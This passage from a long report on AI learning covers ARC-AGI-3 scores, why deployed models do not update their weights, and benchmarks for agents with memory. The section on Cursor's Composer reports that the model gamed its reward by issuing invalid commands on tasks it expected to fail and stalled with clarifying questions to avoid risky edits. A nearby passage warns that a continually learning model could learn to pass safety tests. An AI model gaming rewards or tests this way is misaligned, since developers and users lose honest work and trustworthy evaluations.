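Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. A level that the model does not finish earns nothing. The maximum stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The equation printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and *VISTA* (2026), which evaluates a system on the public games, both give 115%.)

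The levels then count in proportion to their position, so the fifth has five times the weight of the first. For a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, the score is the smaller of these two numbers:

- (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
- (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The second number is an upper limit, so a model that finishes three of five levels cannot get more than 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it plays them. The total is the average over all games, so 100% means the model finished every level and, broadly, needed no more actions than the baseline.

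The baseline is fairly demanding because people who gave up on a level do not affect it. But the claim that humans can solve all the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. A model that completed only the easy first level of each five-level game, at the baseline speed, would have scored 6.7%. Scores rose after March.

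| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Earlier scores are not perfectly comparable with later ones because the organisers reworded the standard instructions around June to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The new wording may have helped a little, but it can hardly explain a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

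### What the adapted setup changed

In the standard setup, a model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote in its replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score to this loss. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an alternative. One setting preserves the reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long session so that it does not drop out of the context window.

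ARC Prize later began using an adapted setup with both features and reporting its results alongside the standard ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, while the lowest score on the adapted setup was 96.7%. The model could evidently work out the rules in either case, but it scored lower on the standard setup because it had trouble keeping track of what it had worked out. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapted setup matches the human test more closely, though the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies.

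Something similar may have lowered the scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, needed an average of 29 steps per level on these games, compared with 47 for people. Five games allow only a crude comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* also disputes that perception was the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers supplied a harness with suitable strategies. The same harness made no difference on another game.

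### Which form of the claim survives?

On the adapted setup, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the reduction on the 25 public games was 64.1%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), although those games are easier and anyone can study them in advance.

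There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing from this result. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most things people have to learn. Developers can also generate large numbers of similar games for training, which *ARC-AGI-3* suggests happened with the earlier puzzles in the series, and the private games only partly protect against this. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but wrote that the key question was how robustly it would model a new environment. The ability is also far from universal among language models. In ARC Prize's results to 20 November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%.

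The score also leaves out thinking, in line with the argument about rehearsal. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of the game than a person, but it did a lot of expensive computation with that experience. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed.

Even so, the best language models now need fewer examples than people to pick up a new task during use, at least when the task is small, has fixed rules and gives clear feedback. What they learn this way may not last, since their weights do not change.

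The claim that language models need far more data than people holds only for training abilities into the weights. People have priors and learn through their senses, so the ratio of 50,000 is a poor measure of how good the learning algorithm is, but models still need the tokens. The models that now learn games faster than people needed pretraining first, and the BabyLM models, which were trained on only a child's share of text, could not reliably learn in context.

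## Why do deployed models not learn from their work?

A language model can work out an unfamiliar game in its context window, but doing so doesn't change its weights. Any lasting improvement has to come from text saved outside the model or from a new version. Researchers know several ways to update weights during use, but each has drawbacks that have kept nearly all developers from using them.

### What happens to one correction

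Suppose a company uses an agent to process purchase orders, and a manager tells it that orders from foreign suppliers need two signatures. The correction becomes part of the text in the context window, so the model can apply the rule to the next order.

If the session runs long, compaction replaces the older part with the model's summary of it. The summary will probably include the two-signature rule, but it may leave out the manager's passing remark that one Irish supplier counts as domestic, because the model has to predict which details will matter later.

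When the session ends, the correction is lost unless the agent or a person has saved it. Most chat products now keep short notes about each user, and coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of a session. These notes take up room in the context window, so longer documents usually stay on disk for the agent to search. But the agent may never look up the rule if nothing in its task indicates that foreign orders are special, and a colleague's agent won't have the rule unless the two share a file.

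If the product's privacy terms allow it, the developer may also keep the conversation and use it to train a later model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and releases it. But one company's signature rule would be wrong for most other customers, so at best the correction might help make the next model slightly more likely to ask about approval rules.

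After a year, an employee would know which suppliers send faulty invoices and which odd-looking orders are normal, but a deployed model loses such knowledge unless someone writes it down. When the model makes a mistake, someone usually patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back, according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 newsletter on AI products.

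### Why not update the weights?

One reason is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved the number one, such as 5 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on sums that involved two. The network learned the new sums but quickly began getting the old ones wrong.

A program with only two weights can show why. It estimates that a domestic order needs *a* signatures and a foreign order needs *a* + *b*. Both weights start at zero.

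1. The program trains on foreign orders, which need two signatures. Its estimate is *a* + *b*. The two weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them equally, to *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The estimate is now correct.
2. Next it trains on domestic orders, which need no signature. Here the estimate is *a* alone, so training lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* at 1.
3. For foreign orders the program now gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is wrong, although it has seen no new information about them.

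The values *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would be right for both kinds of order. Training that alternates between the two converges on these values, because each round halves the remaining error. For the same reason, developers shuffle their training data, and mixing old examples with new ones reduces forgetting. A deployed model receives tasks in whatever sequence they arrive. To protect everything the model has learned, its developer would have to keep training it on a sample of all its earlier material.

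Long training on changing tasks can also make a network worse at learning new things, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. They prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

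Another difficulty is that user feedback is often a poor guide to whether the work was good. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this went wrong. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples were never penalized. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers had to correct the reward both times.

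People could also feed a model false corrections on purpose, but ordinary feedback can do harm too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses a request about software vulnerabilities. Most users who object are legitimate security professionals or annoyed programmers. If the assistant's weights change to satisfy users, it will gradually refuse less, even when a criminal is asking.

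Keeping separate weights for each user would also be expensive. When all customers share one set, a provider can load it once and process many requests together. A private copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters for frontier models is right, a copy of one would take 10 terabytes. A cheaper option is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, often about 1% of their size. But an add-on works only with the model it was trained with, so the provider would have to train a new one for every customer each time it released a new model.

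Finally, safety testers assume that people will use the model they examined. If the weights keep changing, the test results gradually go out of date. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A company can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a network's weights. The Oxford group suggests keeping logs of what a model has learned, testing it again whenever it drifts too far from the version that passed, and storing safety behaviour in a part of the network that does not update. None of these ideas is fully developed, and with frequent testing, a model that learns from everything it encounters could learn to pass the tests.

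### How well do the available methods work?

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They gave the model material in stages and tested it on the current stage as well as earlier and later ones.

| Family | Method | How it adapts the model |
|---|---|---|
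| Prompts | GEPA | A language model reviews past attempts, proposes changes to the instructions and keeps the versions that score best. |
| Prompts | ACE | A language model maintains a list of lessons, adding or dropping items after each batch of work. |
| Supervised training | SFT | Training makes the supplied correct answers more likely. |
| Supervised training | SDFT | Training does the same, but also pulls the model towards the outputs of its previous version. |
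| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | The model attempts each question eight times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | The previous version of the model supplies better and worse attempts, and training favours the better ones. |
| Context compression | Cartridges | The model writes thousands of questions and answers about the material, and training condenses them into a small block of stored data that the model loads before each prompt. |
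| Context compression | In-place TTT | A few weights adjust while the model reads an input, then reset before the next one. |

SDFT and SDPO are both forms of distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, here its own earlier version.

The first test covered three unrelated skills in turn, with 500 examples of each: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. ACE's gains also faded at that point, though it was slightly more stable. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore does not prevent forgetting, because rewriting a prompt for a new task can remove whatever helped with the old one.

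SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. SDPO ended above its starting level in finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse. Some of the losses may be less serious than they look, because each skill required its own answer format and the researchers gave no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format.

The manager's correction is more like the second test, where some facts changed and the rest didn't. The researchers took the facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. They counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the expected answer, and the score is the share of correct answers. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the final stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. On changed facts, GRPO averaged 1.6 points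 above the untrained model, and its largest gain in any stage was 6.2 points. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the untrained model.

With SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but this drop depended on the test's design. Many of the "changed facts" were only reformatted text, and a nearly correct answer could score zero. In an appendix, Harrington and colleagues repeated the experiment with only real changes and with partial credit, and the drop disappeared. However, models trained with SDFT or ordinary supervised training still did not learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. These are small gains for a month's worth of new facts, given that a model can immediately use a fact it reads in its context window.

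In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Correct predictions are often luck, and GRPO, which favours whatever turned out right, lost accuracy on both past and future years. GEPA added general advice about financial analysis to its prompt and also did worse on future years. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years while its score on future years rose to about 62%, and Cartridges scored between 55% and 58% on both. Ordinary supervised training stayed near chance, and In-place TTT averaged 46.9%. With only 50 test reports per year, differences of several points may be random.

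The last test used agents in a copy of Gmail and other web applications, where each step depended on the one before. An agent might create a label, rename it and apply it to an email. On three-step Gmail tasks, ACE's list of lessons raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40%, but it trained on a larger model's successful runs, so it was not learning from its own work. The trained model's success rate on ten-step tasks was only 6.7%.

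No method did well on every kind of change. SDFT pulls the model towards its earlier outputs, which protects old skills but makes outdated beliefs harder to replace. Reinforcement learning can replace them if the reward is trustworthy. Harrington and colleagues warn that the methods might rank differently on larger models, or on models that reason before they answer.

### Did researchers work on the wrong problem?

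In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks that a network's size greatly affects how much it forgets. Lampinen thinks researchers worked on the wrong problem when they spent years inventing ways to stop small networks, some with only a few layers, from forgetting. Language models already go through several stages of training on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

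Lampinen's explanation is that large networks and pretrained ones forget less. In a wider network, the weight changes needed for different tasks overlap less, whereas the two-weight program had to use *a* for everything. Forgetting can also be less complete than it looks. Several studies found that a network's early layers still held information about a task it could no longer do, and that retraining the final layers restored the ability.

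This is good evidence that forgetting is manageable, though the conditions are favourable. Developers train a model in a few stages, choose the data for each, and test the result before release. A model that learned from use might go through thousands of updates on data nobody had selected. Lampinen also accepts that size and pretraining have reduced forgetting but not eliminated it.

The harder problem, on this account, is making each thing a model learns useful for learning the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they do not learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. They can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned over to later work.

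Context distillation is one candidate. The developer of the purchasing agent could have the model answer many questions about orders with the two-signature rule in its context window, then train it to give the same answers without the rule. Lampinen thinks that a combination of notes, document search and distillation may be enough, and that it is often held back by the expense of updating weights frequently or separately for each user. Alternatively, AI systems may need something more like the brain, where connections change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no sharp line between the present conversation and everything earlier.

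### Could better notes be enough?

Some people expect that models will not need to update their weights, because they can keep notes in their context window. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the space for notes will last 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space will last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a model with a longer window that is better at condensing notes. The new model could read the old notes, but it could not use an add-on trained for the old model. Detailed documents can stay on disk, where they take up no context until the model needs them.

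Supporters of this approach blame the early failures of memory features on poor note-taking. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what information a fresh copy of itself would lack. Developers can train this skill by giving a fresh copy the notes and a similar task, then rewarding notes that help and penalizing length. Notes also avoid several of the problems with weights, since people can read, correct and delete them.

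The main objections to relying on notes are that a model may learn less from them than from training, and that some knowledge is hard to write down. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that learning in context typically cannot match the gains from updating weights, and proposes using both. Gradient Flow says that experienced employees could never fully explain their judgement in a prompt, and adds that rereading the same documents in every session costs money.

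The strength of these objections depends on what the model has to learn. A note is an excellent way to store the two-signature rule, but it is much less obvious that notes could teach a person or a model to tell a macrophage from a similar-looking dot on one laboratory's slides.

### What products did by December 2026

As of December 2026, no leading AI lab had announced a general-purpose model that updates its weights from use. Gradient Flow counted more than 20 startups working on some form of continual learning that year, but found that saved memories and revised instructions were arriving before weight updates. Companies were more hesitant to change weights because they would need ways to catch bad data, protect private information and undo mistakes.

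Cursor is a partial exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

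0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's model gets a positive expected reward for making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so it also learns when to show nothing. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The version it introduced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

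By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, its agentic coding model. It could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after collecting billions of tokens of interactions and checking that the update had not made the model worse at other things. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28% more of the updated model's edits stayed in users' code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A later version, Composer 2.5, beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on an independent index of coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

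Cursor avoids many of the obstacles by pooling feedback from a large number of users, giving everyone the same weights and testing each version of its model, Composer, before release. But everyone shares the same model, so Composer does not learn one person's job. Each programmer's corrections are a tiny part of an update for all users. In March 2026, Cursor was still only exploring versions for particular organisations.

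## Do agents get better with experience when they are given a memory?

An agent's weights stay fixed, but it can save a record of earlier work, a file of notes, or programs it has written, and use them in later tasks. Between June and November 2026, several research groups measured how much this helps. Agents with a memory usually did better than agents without one, but the benefits were uneven, and elaborate memory software was often no better than a plain record of everything that had happened.

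### Why learning is hard to measure

A high score does not show that an agent has learned, because a strong model may be able to do the tasks from the start. A rising score doesn't show it either, because the later tasks may be easier. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem by using unfamiliar games, but it measures learning within a single game, whereas an employee has to carry lessons over to new work.

Researchers can get around this by running the same agent on the same tasks twice. In one run the agent keeps its memory. In the other they reset it before each task, so a fresh copy does each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn the difference into a score called normalized gain:

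G = (R₁ − R₀) / (M − R₀)

R₁ is the agent's average reward with experience, R₀ is its average reward without experience, and M is the highest possible reward. If an agent averages 0.40 without its memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so G is 25%. A stronger agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.82 has gained 0.02 out of a possible 0.20, so its G is 10%, which means it has learned less despite its higher score. A negative G means the memory made the agent worse.

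Gain can also mislead, because an agent that does very badly without memory can easily improve on that score. On one task about clinical studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems tested but the lowest final score. Asawa and colleagues therefore report both gain and final score.

### Learning an unfamiliar database

Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, has six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 related problems. Agents forecast furniture sales, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, fix bugs in two software projects, find free radio channels, estimate survival rates for an invented disease, and answer questions about a database. Every task has hidden regularities that a model could not know from pretraining, and two or three experts in the field checked each task for realism.

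The agent has to answer 40 questions about the Amazon product reviews in the database, and it can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score for a correct answer is the fraction of the 15 queries it left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. An agent that remembers these details should need fewer queries on later questions.

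After question 20, the database changes. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that worked before still runs and returns an outdated price. The dates of musical-instrument reviews move to new columns, and 30% of the old values disappear. The agent has to notice these changes and stop relying on part of what it has learned. Asawa and colleagues found that frontier systems often stuck to mistaken early beliefs even after being told their answers were wrong.

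Memory still helped a lot on this task. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with its memory and 0.205 without it, a gain of 43.6%.

The table shows the average gain across all six tasks for seven of the systems. Mem0 extracts short memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next step. ACE, which Harrington's group also tested, keeps a list of lessons. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and compacts it.

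| Type of memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

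The simplest method, keeping the whole history, did best. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did equally well, while notes and ACE did much worse. The differences among the top few systems are within the margin of error. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which calculates the averages slightly differently, the top two tie at 24.1%.

A full history may not be the best memory for a real job. The benchmark's series are short enough that most of the history fits in a context window, but a year of work would not. The researchers also did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

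A gain of 25.4% is better than it sounds, because the maximum score is impossible to achieve on some tasks. Perfect scores would require answering every question in the database task without a query and fixing every bug in the software task in one step. A human baseline would be a better guide than the maximum, but Snorkel AI was still working on one in late November 2026. The leaderboard also had no results for models newer than the original ones.

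Some agents did worse with a memory. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's basic betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes. In the furniture task, one agent concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast steady sales of about 230 a year. A round later it concluded that it had underestimated them, and forecast annual sales rising from 321 to 580 within four years. Each time it reacted to the latest result and gave too little weight to the longer record.

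### An exam based on office work

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to professional work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a company's chips use an old version of a processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The later levels draw on lists and tests from the earlier ones. An agent passes a level only if its work satisfies every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

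The researchers ran each of 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole exam twice. In the first run, an agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work once.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. It finished only 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%) in the second run. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, by 13.2 points, and one system got slightly worse.

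Unlike the gain metric, these results do not separate learning from ability. The agents kept their memory in both runs, so the 5.3 points measure the value of feedback and a second attempt at the same level. The exam's developers say that measuring what agents retain across tasks would require a matched run with the memory reset before each task, which they do not report.

An agent's progress through the levels doesn't show whether it learns from experience either. In the second run, Opus 5 passed the first level of 103 tasks, the second level of 68, the third of 47, the fourth of 40 and the fifth of 28. It passed 66% of the second levels it reached and 85% of the fourth. It may have learned from the earlier levels, or it may have reached the fourth level only in tasks that suited it from the start.

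The harness made a difference. The researchers ran six models in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that work with models from many companies. All six did better in Hermes-Agent, clearing an average of 28.2% of levels in the second run, compared with 16.8% in OpenClaw. But the harnesses differ in more than how they store memories, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

### What agents take from experience

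Agents learn much more from an example that explains the solution than from one that gives only the answer. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models a computation using one worked problem, then tested them on the same computation with new inputs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus got 94% of the new problems right when the lesson included an explanation and program code, but only 6% when the lesson gave just the answer. All seven models did better with the full lesson, by between 32 and 90 percentage points.

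The 94% mostly measures how well a model follows a method, because the full lesson includes code that it can adapt. When it gets only the answer, it has to find the method itself. People at work often learn only that something went wrong and not why, and the results suggest that models would learn much less from that kind of feedback than from a full lesson.

Cheng and colleagues also had models solve mysteries by asking up to 20 questions. They compared each model's score on a new mystery with and without the records of six earlier ones. With the records, Qwen 3.6 Plus's score rose from 24.5 to 37.1 on a 100-point scale. For the other four models, the change could have been due to chance. All of these models were at least several months old when the study came out in September 2026.

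*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Qwen 3.8 Flash on household chores in a simulator. At each step, the agent saw a picture and chose from a list of actions. Agents with no practice completed about 10% of the harder chores, such as tidying a room. After two simpler practice tasks, most completed between 25% and 45%. Whether they kept the full record of their practice or only a summary made no consistent difference.

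One practice task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, but up to five more practice tasks brought no consistent improvement. The agents may have mainly learned how the simulator works, rather than getting steadily better at housework. Each basic action takes three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up, and a single example is enough to show this. Practice also sharply reduced the number of actions that the simulator could not carry out, which fits this explanation.

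### Faster starts, similar results

Research is a good place to look for longer-lasting benefits, because scientists reuse methods and programs from one project to the next. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues gave agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use. Agents had 30 minutes for each problem and either kept their conversation and files from earlier problems or started afresh.

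The researchers scored each agent's final solution from 0 to 100. They also measured how quickly the agent found good solutions by averaging its best score so far over the 30 minutes. The table shows how many points each agent gained from keeping its memory.

| Model | Gain in average score during the session | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
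| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with a memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. Agents with a memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the session and by 1.2 points at the end. Most of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes in Kimi K3's case. Once the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent had any advantage left.

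A head start is still useful in practice, since many workers face deadlines and computing time costs money. On the artificial problems, where the researchers knew exactly what they had in common, the advantage tended to be larger on later problems, which suggests that useful experience was building up. But a series of five problems is too short to show whether that would continue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 80 without memory, so they had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.6, which scored 70.

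To test whether the memory's content mattered, Qin and colleagues gave fresh agents written lessons from earlier problems in the same series, lessons from an unrelated series, or no lessons. Relevant lessons did not reliably lead to better final results than unrelated ones. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds helped about equally, so some of the benefit may have come from general advice. In one case, a very specific lesson led Sonnet 4.6 to stay with a weaker type of model. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little.

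### Do newer models learn more?

Most of these studies used models that newer ones had replaced by December 2026. The best evidence on newer models comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. Each attempt has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent can keep notes, which it needs because its context window fills up several times per attempt.

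Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this score with the score of an agent that gets only two attempts. In July 2026, the difference was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, in one version of the test. Other frontier models achieved two or three more.

An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. It has since found that more capable models take better notes. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the models themselves, although Epoch also clarified the instructions and tried a version with several cooperating agents during the same period.

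Epoch also paid people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best, partly because they play well from the start. Astra's first results also relied on one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's planning. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch has since removed it from the standard test.

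### How the forecasts have done

Patel and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts about continual learning besides Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution during 2026. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person does. Transformer reports that Amodei said that summer there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems".

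With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong. No research group has shown an agent improving steadily over weeks in one workplace, and the agents in these studies often misused what they had stored. But Douglas did not say what would count as satisfying, and someone who only wanted agents to benefit from their own notes could argue that they now do.

Amodei gave no date, so his remark is harder to judge, but Epoch's results favour it. Agents went from learning almost nothing to learning something useful in about three months, with no new kind of memory. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had predicted this kind of progress. He said larger systems would come to learn in a way indistinguishable from how people do, though agents are still far from that. Patel's forecast has years to run, and nothing so far contradicts it.

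Some of the optimism at the start of 2026 was about new designs that do change weights during use. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that adjusts its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning method updates some layers quickly and others slowly to limit forgetting. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably only made the model forget a little less. To meet Liu's own, much higher standard, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn without overwriting what it knew.

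In a small 2026 survey, seven AI safety researchers estimated the chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. One who said 40% would have said about 65% for working prototypes, because cost, reliability or security might delay wider use. With so few answers, the survey mainly shows that people who study the subject disagree.

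The claim that a deployed model does not get lastingly better at a job by doing it is becoming less true. It still holds for most products, and nobody has tested an agent for long enough to refute it. But the best agents now outperform fresh copies of themselves over dozens of related problems, and on Epoch's game the difference has grown quickly. That trend comes from a single game over a few months, so this verdict is tentative. Sutton's stricter claim, that the network itself does not learn from experience, still holds for the leading general-purpose models. Every improvement in these studies came from text and files stored outside the weights.

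## How well can these models handle objects through robots?

In most tests so far, models worked with text or on-screen games. To handle an object, a model has to turn camera images into movements of a robot's joints, quickly and accurately enough that the object does not slip, break or fall over. In July 2026, the best learned system in an academic test on real robot arms succeeded in 13% of its attempts, while people steering the same arms succeeded in all of theirs. Scores have risen quickly since then, mainly because general language models have become much better at controlling robots.

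### Two ways to control a robot

Robotics researchers call whatever chooses a robot's next movement a policy. One kind of policy is a vision-language-action model. Its developers usually start with a language model that can take in images, and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing tasks with the robot by remote control. In use, the model repeats four steps:

1. Cameras above the table and on the robot's wrists take pictures, and sensors report the position of each joint.
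2. The model takes in the pictures, the joint positions and an instruction such as "stack the bowls".
3. It outputs a short run of movement, often about a second long. At 25 commands a second, for two arms that each have six joints and a gripper, that comes to 25 × 14 = 350 numbers.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the run, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

These models are small enough to react quickly. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, many robots pair one of them with a slower language model that decides what to do. In Helix, a system from the humanoid-robot company Figure, the fast model sends 200 commands a second.

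The alternative is to let a general language model choose the movements itself. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine such models control of a pair of real arms. The loop looks similar but runs much more slowly:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, pictures from three cameras and the position of both arms.
2. The model works out what to do and specifies where each gripper should go. This takes seven numbers per arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.
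3. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there. It also keeps the arm within its operating limits and restricts how far it can travel in one action.
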